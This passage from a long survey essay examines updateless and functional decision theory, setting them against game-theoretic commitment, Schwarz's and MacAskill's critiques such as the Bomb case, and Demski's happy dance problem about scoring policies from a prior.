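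In the comments, Dai softened his complaint that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, had presented FDT as a clear advance. He wrote that UDT had looked like a clear advance early on, because it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew the others would stay open for so long. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that progress in her field had strengthened the case for the intuition behind UDT, though not for any of the old formal versions. Dai still called most of the problems wide open and was reluctant to become much more confident in UDT because of her work.

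He also wrote that the general hope is for UDT agents to cooperate despite slight or even large differences in their code. Otherwise, the claim that they cooperate with each other would be false or have little practical importance. Another commenter was not sure this hope was justified and expected cooperation based on similarity to break down easily.

### Whether the gap belongs to updatelessness

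A defender of updatelessness can accept all these objections to FDT and reply that they concern how FDT models dependence, not the advice to choose by the prior. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* similarly identifies a simple lesson in Dai's original post that is easy to detach from the rest of the theory. The five-and-ten problem supports the reply because it involves no observation, so even an agent that updates on everything it sees can find the spurious proof. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that CDT needs a graph in which the agent's act is a single node, and that nobody knows how to get one from a description of the agent's transistors.

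But updatelessness gives distinctive advice only when something in the world responds to what the agent would do in other circumstances. For the reply to succeed in general, its defenders need a method for working out that response from a description of the world, including how any predictor works. The method can't suppose that a program returns an output it doesn't return, and it must score policies that the agent is certain it won't follow. Meacham's evidential formula can't score such policies as it stands, because it uses probabilities conditional on the agent following each strategy. Causal counterfactuals avoid that problem, but an agent that uses them to rank policies pays in retro blackmail. The reply's defenders would have to supply a better method or argue that paying is correct.

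They could also limit the claim to problems whose rules specify how everyone else responds to each policy. The reply then works, but it doesn't cover agents that have to discover for themselves how a predictor's forecast depends on their own code.

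## The view that game theory already had the idea

Game theorists study problems whose rules determine how everyone's choices combine, and they were analyzing choices between whole plans long before 2009. On this view, the sound part of updatelessness was already in the textbooks, so no new idea has to survive the problem of logical counterfactuals.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, described a strategy as a set of rules for how a player behaves in every possible situation of the game. In modern terms, a strategy gives an act for each of the player's information sets, which are groups of situations that the player can't tell apart when choosing. The normal form of a game lists every player's strategies and the payoffs from each combination. It treats the players as if they all chose their strategies once, before play began, and choosing a strategy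 this way is the same as policy selection.

In the card game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice has two information sets, one for a high card and one for a low card, and can show or hide the card in each, so she has four strategies. If Bob knows which one she is using, she loses the least on average by always hiding her card.

But hiding both cards does not follow from the normal form alone. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose Bob says one half whenever he sees no card. With his replies held fixed, Alice can cut her average loss from 25 cents to 12.5 cents by showing her low cards, so hiding both is not an equilibrium. It is her best strategy only if Bob's estimates respond to the strategy itself. Game theorists have long modeled that response by letting Alice commit to a strategy first.

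### What a first mover gains

In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg argued that a firm does better against a rival if it can commit to how much it will produce before the rival chooses. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage with a small game. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
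| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, player 1 gets 1 more from Up than from Down in either column. Player 2 therefore expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1. If player 1 can first bind herself to Down and show player 2 that she has, he plays Right and she gets 2. Merely announcing Down doesn't work, because he expects her to switch to Up, which would give her 3 if he played Right.

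She can do better still by binding herself to a probability. If she plays Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, Right is still his better reply, and she gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. She can get as close to 2.5 as she likes by moving closer to an even split.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who can commit to probabilities over her actions does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. Roughly, she can always commit to what she would have played anyway. Committing to a single action may not be enough, since nobody gains by binding themselves to Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In two-player zero-sum games, such as two-player poker, committing to the best probabilities neither helps nor hurts.

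Thomas Schelling studied the same advantage in bargaining and deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who makes a threat says that if it fails, she will do something she would rather not do. The threat works only if the other side believes she will carry it out, so she can gain by giving up the freedom to reconsider.

### Policies that tempt their makers

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, brought the problem into economic policy. They call a policy consistent if each period's decision is the best one given what has already happened and given that later decisions will follow the same principle. They show that a consistent policy generally does not give the best overall results, even when everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker understands the economy. This happens, they argue, because planning is a game against rational people, not against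 nature, and people act on what they expect the government to do later.

Suppose it is best for nobody to live on a flood plain, but worth building dams once houses are there. If people knew that the government would never build the dams, they would not live there. But they expect the government to do what is best once the houses exist, so they move in and it builds the dams. This resembles counterfactual blackmail, where an agent known to refuse never receives the demand. Patents raise a similar problem, except that the aim is to encourage an action rather than deter it. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expect that have less reason to invent.

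Their main example is inflation. In their model

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*,

where u is unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that people expect, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. If expectations are already fixed, the government can lower unemployment by raising inflation above them. But people foresee this, so on average xᵉ equals x and unemployment stays at u*. The economy ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. A government bound to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation. Kydland and Prescott blame the absence of any mechanism to make future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people do now.

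The economist Woodford (1999), in *Commentary*, came closer to updatelessness by dropping the mechanism. He considers a central bank facing a brief shock that pushes prices up. If the bank decides afresh each quarter, it returns output to normal as soon as the shock has passed. A better plan keeps output a little low for several more quarters, so that prices fall. Firms that expect this raise their prices less during the shock. But once the shock has passed, the bank has already had this benefit, and following the plan only does harm. In Woodford's model, the expected loss is 65 for a bank that follows the plan, 84 for one that decides afresh, and 85 for one that draws up the best plan each quarter as if it would follow it, then replaces it the next quarter.

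The economist Lars Svensson had objected that it was arbitrary to bind a bank to whatever looked best on one particular date. Woodford replied that the bank should follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to long ago, even if it never made that commitment. He called this the timeless perspective.

Woodford's rule also deals with a difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein found in CDT agents that rewrite themselves. Such an agent treats predictions made before the rewriting as fixed. Likewise, a central bank that commits itself on a given date treats the expectations people formed earlier as fixed, so its best plan starts with one last burst of stimulus that exploits those expectations. Woodford removes the burst by moving the date of the imagined commitment back indefinitely. *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?* calls the ordinary commitment plan "strategically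 incoherent", because the bank has a reason to depart from it every period, and presents Woodford's rule as an attempt to avoid this without the worse results of deciding afresh each period.

Woodford's bank is only partly updateless. It ignores the fact that a past shock is over, but if it learns that its model of the economy was wrong, it works out what it would have wanted to commit to under the new model. Meacham's second version of cohesive decision theory similarly allows for doubts about the agent's initial credences.

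Woodford also answers the objection that nothing would make the bank keep to its rule. He says this amounts to claiming that rational people are incapable of self-control or ethical behaviour, and notes that most industrial countries' central banks did bring inflation down in the 1980s. But central banks also have reputations to protect, and Nesov excluded reputation from counterfactual mugging, so their discipline is weak evidence that someone should pay Omega.

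### Why game theorists reject some of the best plans

Game theory also contains a principle that works against updatelessness, called subgame perfect equilibrium. In his 1994 Nobel lecture, Reinhard Selten traced this principle to a paper he published in 1965 and called it the simplest refinement of ordinary equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the players know what has happened so far. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players won't reach if they follow their strategies.

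*Subgame Perfection* introduces the idea with a coffee van that is thinking of parking near a university where a chain already trades. Suppose the chain earns 5 if the van stays away, 2 if the van comes and the chain leaves its prices alone, and 0 if the van comes and the chain starts a price war. The van earns 0, 2 and −1 in the same cases. In one Nash equilibrium, the chain plans to start a price war if the van comes, and the van stays away. The van would lose money by coming, and the chain loses nothing by its plan because it never has to carry it out. But if the van did come, the chain would earn more by leaving its prices alone. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the price-war plan, and the van comes.

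An updateless chain might choose the price war. Suppose the van tries to predict the chain's policy, and e is the chance that it comes by mistake when the chain would fight. Planning to fight is then worth 5 × (1 − e), and planning to leave prices alone is worth 2. If e is below 0.6, planning to fight is the better policy, and the updateless chain starts the war if the van comes.

Subgame perfection allows the same threat if the chain can bind itself. Suppose it first signs a contract to pay someone 3 if the van comes and the chain doesn't fight. Leaving its prices alone would then bring it 2 − 3 = −1, so fighting is its best response if the van comes. The van stays away, and the strategies are subgame perfect. Nesov's contract for people who might meet Omega works the same way.

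Game theory has therefore absorbed only part of updatelessness. Its strategies are policies, and its theory of commitment identifies the policy a player would do best to bind herself to. But in the standard theory, binding yourself is a move, and a player without that move has to do what is best when her turn comes. The reference article *Game Theory* draws a similar line between cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements before play, and noncooperative games, in which agreements can't be enforced. Under UDT, a rational player follows the best plan whether or not anything binds her, which is close to what philosophers call resolute choice.

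Both theories can assume that players foresee one another's rational choices. In Conitzer's game, if a rational player 1 always switches to Up, player 2 foresees this and plays Left. If a rational player 1 keeps to the best plan, player 2 foresees that and plays Right. Game theory's usual answer depends on a view of rational choice that updateless theorists reject, so it can't settle the dispute.

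### Whether commitment makes a different game

Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would see the Stackelberg outcome as the solution to a different game, in which one player moves first, rather than as a new kind of solution. They would solve that game by subgame perfection. A slide from a University of Illinois course gives the economist's reaction as "nothing new here". Someone with this view could treat updatelessness as ordinary game theory with an extra move at the start.

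Conitzer disagrees about the Stackelberg case, partly for practical reasons. When the leader can commit to probabilities, the game with the extra move has infinitely many branches, one for each mixture. The original table needs only a short calculation for each column. Right is a best reply for player 2 if player 1 plays Down at least half the time, and her best such mixture, half and half, is worth 2.5 to her. Left is a best reply if she plays Up at least half the time, and the most she can then get is 1. She therefore chooses half and half. The same method handles large tables efficiently, whereas approximating the infinite game requires trying a number of mixtures that grows exponentially with the number of rows.

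Policy selection could be worth studying separately for similar reasons, even if every problem it solves is equivalent to some game with an extra move. Conitzer also reports Schelling's further worry that once we have written commitment into a game as one more move, we are in a sense no longer studying commitment.

### Commitment theory

The essay that treats following an old plan as cooperation with one's past self proposes renaming the whole subject commitment theory. Commitment theory would ask how we should bind our future selves to irrational choices, leaving decision theory to ask which choices are rational. The essay begins with blackmail by a good predictor, where both sides agree that you should bind yourself in advance not to pay if you can. It then suggests making one general resolution now, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. A person who keeps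 this resolution will act as FDT recommends without having to believe that each act is rational.

This would let a causal decision theorist and a defender of UDT agree about what to do in many cases and disagree only about what to call it. But the author says that we still need the correct counterfactuals to work out which resolutions are good, for example when dealing with someone similar but not identical to you. By CDT's standards, the resolution also cannot affect predictions made before it. The author replies that hardly anyone has been predicted accurately enough beforehand for this to matter. That is plausible for people, but not for the agent in retro blackmail. The author prefers the usual framing, arguing that nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions in the end.

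Defenders of UDT can also reply that predictors and copies reward a disposition, whether or not anyone has made a resolution. Suppose that in Conitzer's game player 2 sees no commitment but tries to predict player 1, playing Right if he expects Down and Left if he expects Up. The game is then a small version of Newcomb's problem. Playing Down is like taking only the opaque box, which holds 2 or nothing, and playing Up is like also taking a second box that holds 1. If he is right with probability q whichever she plays, Down gives her 2q on average and Up gives her q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so Down does better when q is above three quarters. Against a very good predictor, a player who simply tends to play Down gets nearly 2 on average without having signed or promised anything.

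A game theorist can still add a first move in which something, such as the player's upbringing or her programmer, fixes her disposition, and let the predictor observe it. This gives the right payoffs, but the advice is for whoever makes that first move. Nesov's player has just heard of the game and already knows that the coin landed tails, so she can no longer make it. The extra move also doesn't explain what the predictor responds to. A contract that both players can read settles this, because player 2 responds to its terms. But if player 2 responds to how player 1 reasons, someone has to work out which other ways of reasoning would have led player 2 to the same prediction. Drawing FDT's graph requires answering the same question.

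## The view that the best plan and the rational act come apart

Even if someone worked out exactly how predictors respond to different ways of reasoning, and everyone agreed on the score of every policy, defenders of CDT and EDT would still refuse to pay Omega once they knew that the coin had landed tails. They can accept that paying is the better policy by the prior, and even that it is good to be the kind of person who pays, but they deny that this makes paying rational for someone Omega has just asked. If they are right, updatelessness could still serve as advice about what sort of agent to become, but not as a norm about what to do.

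The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this view in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). According to Schwarz, decision theorists have long accepted that it is sometimes better to be irrational. Suppose a blackmailer wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and she wrongly blackmails fewer than one refuser in a million, an agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) refuses to pay. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

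He admits that this is a weak objection. Yudkowsky and Soares find paying as irrational as he finds refusing, and he says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a seemingly neutral claim, that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent both receive the demand for $1, the CDT agent does far better. FDT agents can do better if we also count the demands they never receive. But then the result depends on their surroundings, since someone might punish people for using FDT.

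Schwarz also describes a case where, in his view, FDT agents do not do better in any meaningful statistical sense. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Say that a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 8 and never existing 0. Let r be the probability that you would not exist if FDT advised against having children. Not having children then scores 10 × (1 − r) and having them scores 8, so an FDT agent has children if r is above one fifth. You know that you exist, but FDT leaves this fact out of the calculation.

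A commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned this way, because the first ancestor had no such reason to have children. The commenter added that if the link between father and child is only probable, FDT still makes it more likely that you exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant a probable link, but he did not accept that FDT does better.

He also points out that agents can resist blackmail without FDT. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with her. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

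### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill presents a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking it means slowly burning to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose. If she predicted you would take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one. If she predicted you would take the left box, she put nothing in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

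| Policy | If she predicts correctly | If she makes a mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take left | Lose nothing | Burn to death | D ÷ 10^24 |
| Take right | Lose $100 | Lose $100 | $100 |

Here D is the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. Taking the left box is the better policy unless D is more than $10^26. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of such a death to save $100 has a D of at most $100 billion, so if she follows FDT, she takes the left box even though she can see the bomb.

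CDT and EDT agents take the right box. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. He allows that a lot of work might solve FDT's problems with deciding when two processes depend on each other, but says any form of FDT will violate this principle.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied under MacAskill's post that taking left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. But the person looking at the bomb can still take the right-hand box, while the gambler has nothing left to decide. Demski also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should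 have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they handle that whole process. This is a reasonable way to compare agent designs, but the person in front of the boxes could agree and still ask why she should choose her act by the same test.

The gambler comparison also relies on the bomb being very unlikely. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes a case in which the bad situation is common. Everyone in the world falls asleep, and a 99.9% accurate predictor wakes you only if he predicts that thirty years later you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. People with the policy of cutting nearly always wake up, and then have to do it. A defender of FDT can answer that they still do better than the people who never wake. The critic objects that someone who has already been awake for thirty years gains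 nothing by cutting.

Another commenter asked what MacAskill's simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees an empty left box, it will take that box. A real bomb then shows that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT also recommends the right box. If the simulation sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she will reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation and that taking left will kill her if she is real, so she takes right. The commenter conceded that UDT can't give this answer, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". On this account, the Bomb argument works against applying UDT to people with selfish values.

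Someone answered that, before she opened her eyes, even this person would have wanted to bind herself to taking left. The commenter agreed but didn't know how to reply if she pointed out that she had not bound herself.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* repairs the Bomb case by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb, without necessarily simulating you, but describes the debate as an impasse. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) emphasizes that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. But MacAskill uses this dependence to work out what FDT recommends in Bomb, and he still rejects the recommendation.

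One of MacAskill's other objections does fail. Suppose your prior was that you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that judging by the prior would have you choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to take whichever you turn out to like, so an updateless agent chooses hummus too.

MacAskill proposes using CDT to assess everything separately, including acts, characters and rules. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can tell what you are like. The commitment essay objects that this approach doesn't recommend being someone who pays in counterfactual mugging if you first consider the problem after a deterministic coin has landed tails. MacAskill could accept this result,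 since on his view refusing is the right act.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Defenders of updatelessness also complain that agents who update work against their earlier plans. Philosophers distinguish three ways of choosing over time. A naive chooser picks whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at each later point, starting from the last, and considers only plans she will follow. A resolute chooser, the kind Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book, adopts the best plan and keeps to it even when another act has come to look better.

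Suppose Omega explains the deal before tossing the coin, and the naive and sophisticated choosers both update when they learn the result.

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act on tails | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuse | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuse | $0 |
| Resolute | Pay | Pay | +$4,950 |

Omega foresees both refusals and pays nothing on heads. The naive chooser expects $4,950 because she wrongly expects to pay. The sophisticated chooser knows that she will refuse, so if someone offers her a binding contract for $200, she buys it and can expect $4,750. The naive chooser sees no need for one.

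The sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent if that means never abandoning your own plan, but she won't pay unless something binds her to do so. Dynamic consistency in this sense therefore doesn't support updatelessness.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses the same name for a stronger principle. It holds that a plan is rational to choose, supposing you could be sure of following it, if and only if each act in it is rational when its turn comes. The sophisticated chooser violates this principle in the mugging. Schwarz thinks it can fail even when you learn nothing relevant between your choices, and illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the box, you must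 bet on whether she predicted you correctly. Betting that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25. Two of the four possible plans are:

| Plan | She expected one box | She expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong brings $50 more in either case. But you are almost certain that she predicts correctly, so you will later bet that she was right. Suppose you expect to take one box, and so believe she predicted it. Taking one box then gives you $125, while taking both gives you $25 because you would lose the bet. A sophisticated CDT agent can therefore end up following the worse plan.

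Schwarz doesn't see this as a fault in CDT. He argues that you control only your present act and should treat your later acts like those of another person. Similarly, neither defector in a Prisoner's Dilemma could have brought about mutual cooperation alone. A resolute chooser would deny that her later self is so much like a stranger, since that self can remember the plan and care about keeping it.

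Even if she is right, updatelessness doesn't follow. In Nesov's original story, Omega explains the deal only after the toss, so you have no earlier plan to keep. Meacham points out that his theory, unlike McClennen's, doesn't require agents to have made plans or commitments earlier. Updateless theories similarly ask you to follow a plan you would have made. Loyalty to your actual plans can't justify this, so updatelessness needs a further argument.

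### Whether a rule should recommend itself

One candidate is that a decision rule should recommend itself. The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, so we can ask which theory each one recommends. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending, for someone with given credences and utilities, if the rule gives its highest ranking to a strategy that its followers might carry out. He doesn't expect rules to pass this test for everyone. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but knows she will forget this, may do better by always betting on heads than by following EDT with her later credences. Because the fault there lies in her memory, he considers only agents who expect to update properly, keep the same utilities and follow the rule.

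Even for these agents, EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where it ranks the strategy of always leaving the $1,000 above the strategy of following EDT. CDT fails in Satan's Apple, where it ranks a strategy of stopping after a hundred pieces above the strategy of following CDT. Meacham considers these failures a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another rule.

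In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) makes the stronger claim that no theory can be correct if it recommends against itself. If such a theory were correct, it would be irrational to use it, since that is one of its verdicts. But Pettigrew thinks it can never be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct.

Passing the test proves much less, because a theory that permits every option also recommends itself. So does Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Pettigrew supposes that you will face an unknown choice between two options, with utilities between 0 and 1. Both options might give 0, so every theory has the same worst case, and by Maximin's standard it is as good as any other. Yet following Maximin can lead to a certain loss. Suppose you are offered 1 for sure or a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and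 then 1 for sure or a gamble that pays 3 if it doesn't rain and 0 otherwise. If you follow Maximin, you take the 1 both times and end up with 2, although the two gambles together would have guaranteed 3.

Pettigrew shows that ordinary expected utility theory passes a version of the test in which the options are independent of the state of the world, which excludes predictors who respond to the agent's choice. In that setting, using a theory matters only because of the options it leads you to pick. With Omega, being someone who follows a particular theory can also bring you money. Schwarz and MacAskill can therefore deny that it is always rational to use the correct theory, because someone may reward people for using a different one.

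They can make the same point about updateless theories, since an agent that chooses by policy would want to replace its rule if Omega fined people for using it. Every theory recommends against itself in some such circumstances, so the test has to exclude unfair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. Schwarz replies that by this standard CDT's defenders will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

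The result also depends on when the agent applies the test. Before the toss, a person who updates would rather become someone who pays. After Omega has asked for the $100, she expects a rule that pays to cost her $100 and her own rule to cost her nothing, so she now prefers to keep her own rule. Anyone who counts only the answer from before the toss is already assuming that the prior should decide.

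Demski still counts it against CDT and EDT that their followers would often choose FDT for later problems. This is a problem for anyone who believes a rational agent would always want to stay rational, but Schwarz and MacAskill don't believe that.

None of these arguments decides the matter without an intuition about whether the odds before an observation should still guide someone who has made it. Appeals to cases don't help much either. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) supports FDT with counterexamples to CDT and EDT, but Schwarz knows of no case where he thinks CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic answer. If we solved the problem of logical counterfactuals, the person in front of the bomb would know how the predictor would have responded to a different policy. MacAskill already grants her that knowledge and still thinks she should pay the $100.

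## Whether a policy can be scored without logical counterfactuals

The descriptions of many decision problems almost fully specify each policy's score. In counterfactual mugging, we know from the rules what each policy earns, so we can compare two agents that could both exist, without having to suppose that a program returns an output it doesn't return.

Demski and Garrabrant observed that a problem written this way relies on a model that already separates the agent from the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter call such models dualistic in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015). In these models, the agent influences its environment only by acting, and the environment contains no other information about the agent. This is accurate for a program that plays chess. We then need only the probability of each outcome given each act, as in Leonard Savage's classical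 theory.

The description of Newcomb's problem does not determine those probabilities without a choice of decision theory. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Conditioning on the act, as EDT does, gives scores of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. With the same initial beliefs, intervening on the act, as CDT does, leaves the box's chance of being full at one half, so the scores are $500,000 and $501,000.

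An updateless agent that has only a prior therefore needs a way to score policies from that prior. The natural candidate is to condition the prior on the agent following each policy, as Meacham's evidential formula does.

### The happy dance problem

In *The Happy Dance Problem* (2017), Abram Demski shows that this is harder than it looks, crediting the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant. In his example, an agent may receive a pile of money, and if it does, it can do a happy dance. It would rather not, because it finds dancing embarrassing, but it thinks it probably will.

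| What happens | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money and a dance | 0.4 | $900 |

Nobody is predicting the agent, and dancing doesn't earn it the money. Never dancing should be worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, and always dancing should be worth 0.5 × $900 = $450. An agent that updates has no difficulty, because it compares $1,000 with $900 once it has the money.

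Now suppose the agent chooses a policy from the prior. The simplest way to express "if I get the money, I dance" is as a material conditional, which is false only if the agent gets the money and doesn't dance. Conditioning on it removes the 0.1 from the table, so the chance of money becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.444, and the policy scores $400. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" removes the 0.4, so the chance of money falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.6 and the policy scores about $167. The agent therefore chooses to dance. Because it expected to dance, supposing that it won't removes most of the worlds in which it gets money, but none of the worlds without money.

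Empirical updatelessness is hard to define even when there is no uncertainty about mathematics. Demski thinks people overlooked this because they would add a variable for the policy and fill in the probabilities of everything else given each policy. He calls this cheating, because anyone who fills in those probabilities must already know how to condition on a policy.

The same method gives strange results in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent thinks it 80% likely that it would pay on tails, and 80% likely that Omega will pay it on heads. Conditioning on "if tails, I pay" gives a score of $4,400, and conditioning on "if tails, I refuse" gives about $6,667, so the agent refuses. If both probabilities are 20%, the scores are $1,650 and about $1,111, so it pays. In each case it prefers the policy it thought less likely, because conditioning on that policy raises the probability of heads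 more.

A commenter objected that an updateless agent would never do the dance, so it shouldn't expect to. Demski agreed that this was a serious issue. But a prior that is accurate about the agent doesn't remove the difficulty. If d is the agent's probability of dancing if it gets the money, dancing scores $900 × d ÷ (1 + d) and not dancing scores $1,000 × (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d). Dancing scores higher whenever d is above about 0.54, so an agent that is almost sure it will dance, or almost sure it won't, has reason to do what it expects, which makes either expectation self-confirming.

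We could tell the agent to adopt whichever self-confirming expectation is better. Demski replies that this already requires more than a probability distribution, because the agent must ask what would follow from having a different one. The rule could also give wrong answers about a predictor whose calculation differs slightly from the agent's own.

### One set of probabilities, two problems

Demski describes an earlier repair that changes only the probability of dancing given the money. We set it to 1 for the policy of dancing and 0 for the policy of not dancing, and leave the chance of money at one half. This gives the correct values of $450 for dancing and $500 for not dancing.

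Suppose instead that a predictor decides whether to leave the money, and usually leaves it for agents who would dance on finding it. This is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where dancing corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. The three probabilities could be the same as before, so under the repair the agent again doesn't dance, which here means taking both boxes. Any rule that uses only those three numbers must give the same result in both stories. In counterfactual mugging, the repair changes what happens on tails but leaves Omega's payment on heads unchanged, so the agent refuses to pay.

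Demski's preferred solution adds facts about what the agent's code would do on inputs it doesn't receive. He calls these observation counterfactuals. "On seeing the money, I would dance" can then be true in a world without money, which lets us split the 0.5 in the original table. The split can differ between the two stories, for example like this:

| World | Nobody predicts | A predictor leaves the money |
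|---|---|---|
| Money, would dance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Money, wouldn't dance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No money, would dance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No money, wouldn't dance | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score for dancing | $450 | $720 |
| Score for not dancing | $500 | $200 |

The method now recommends dancing only for the predictor. It also recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, because "on tails, I would pay" can be true in worlds where the coin lands heads, and in those worlds it is correlated with Omega's payment.

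A program's output on an input it never receives is an ordinary mathematical fact. An agent that is still unsure of that output can condition on either possibility without supposing anything it knows to be false. Once it has worked out the answer, conditioning on any other answer again means dividing by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model of the world to give every act nonzero probability, but they also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so the model never exactly matches the agent.

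The larger gap concerns the third and fourth rows. Demski doesn't know where the agent would get its beliefs about them, and finds these counterfactuals almost as mysterious as probabilities that someone simply wrote in.

### Conditioning on an act or on a whole plan

Everitt, Leike and Hutter found two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. The agent can condition on its next act alone, or on everything it plans to do for the rest of its life. To condition on a plan, they keep only the histories in which the agent never departs from it. A history in which the agent never meets a kitten can't conflict with a plan about kittens, so conditioning on a plan again means conditioning on a material conditional.

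In one example, half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them sick, a loss of 10, and also makes them like petting kittens. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4. Among agents that skip the doctor, all the healthy ones then meet a kitten, but only one in five infected ones do. Petting is worth 1, but infected agents pet 80% of the time and healthy ones only 20%. Petting is therefore evidence of infection, so an EDT agent that meets a kitten leaves it alone.

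Going to the doctor scores −4. If the agent conditions only on skipping the doctor, skipping scores −30/7, or about −4.3, so it goes. If it conditions on its whole plan, the published score for skipping is −110/31, or about −3.5, so it stays away, because it treats its plan not to pet a kitten it may never meet as evidence that it is healthy.

The second score depends on a quirk of the calculation. In the formal version, the agent still answers yes or no when no kitten appears, although the answer has no effect. Conditioning on this empty choice halves the weight of those histories, which all belong to infected agents. If we drop the empty choice, conditioning on the plan not to pet raises the probability of infection slightly, to 51%, because healthy agents meet more kittens and so the plan excludes more of them. Skipping the doctor then scores −210/41, or about −5.1, and both agents see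 the doctor. The two rules still disagree at other fees, such as 4.5, where the agent that conditions on its act skips the doctor and the one that conditions on its plan goes. The choice of rule does change the verdict, but which agent sees the doctor depends on how we count histories in which the plan has no effect.

The researchers also require the agent to choose a plan that it will still want to follow at every later step. This prevents the happy dance mistake, since an agent holding the money would rather not dance. The requirement also rules out updatelessness. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. If the agent conditions on its plan, looking and then taking one box scores $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But an agent that had looked would take both boxes, so it declines to look. It would refuse to pay Omega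 after seeing tails for the same reason.

CDT gives the same results whether it evaluates acts or policies. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on later acts provides no evidence about anything earlier. A causal theorist who wants evaluating policies to give different results has to intervene on something that comes before the prediction.

### A causal model with a node for the policy

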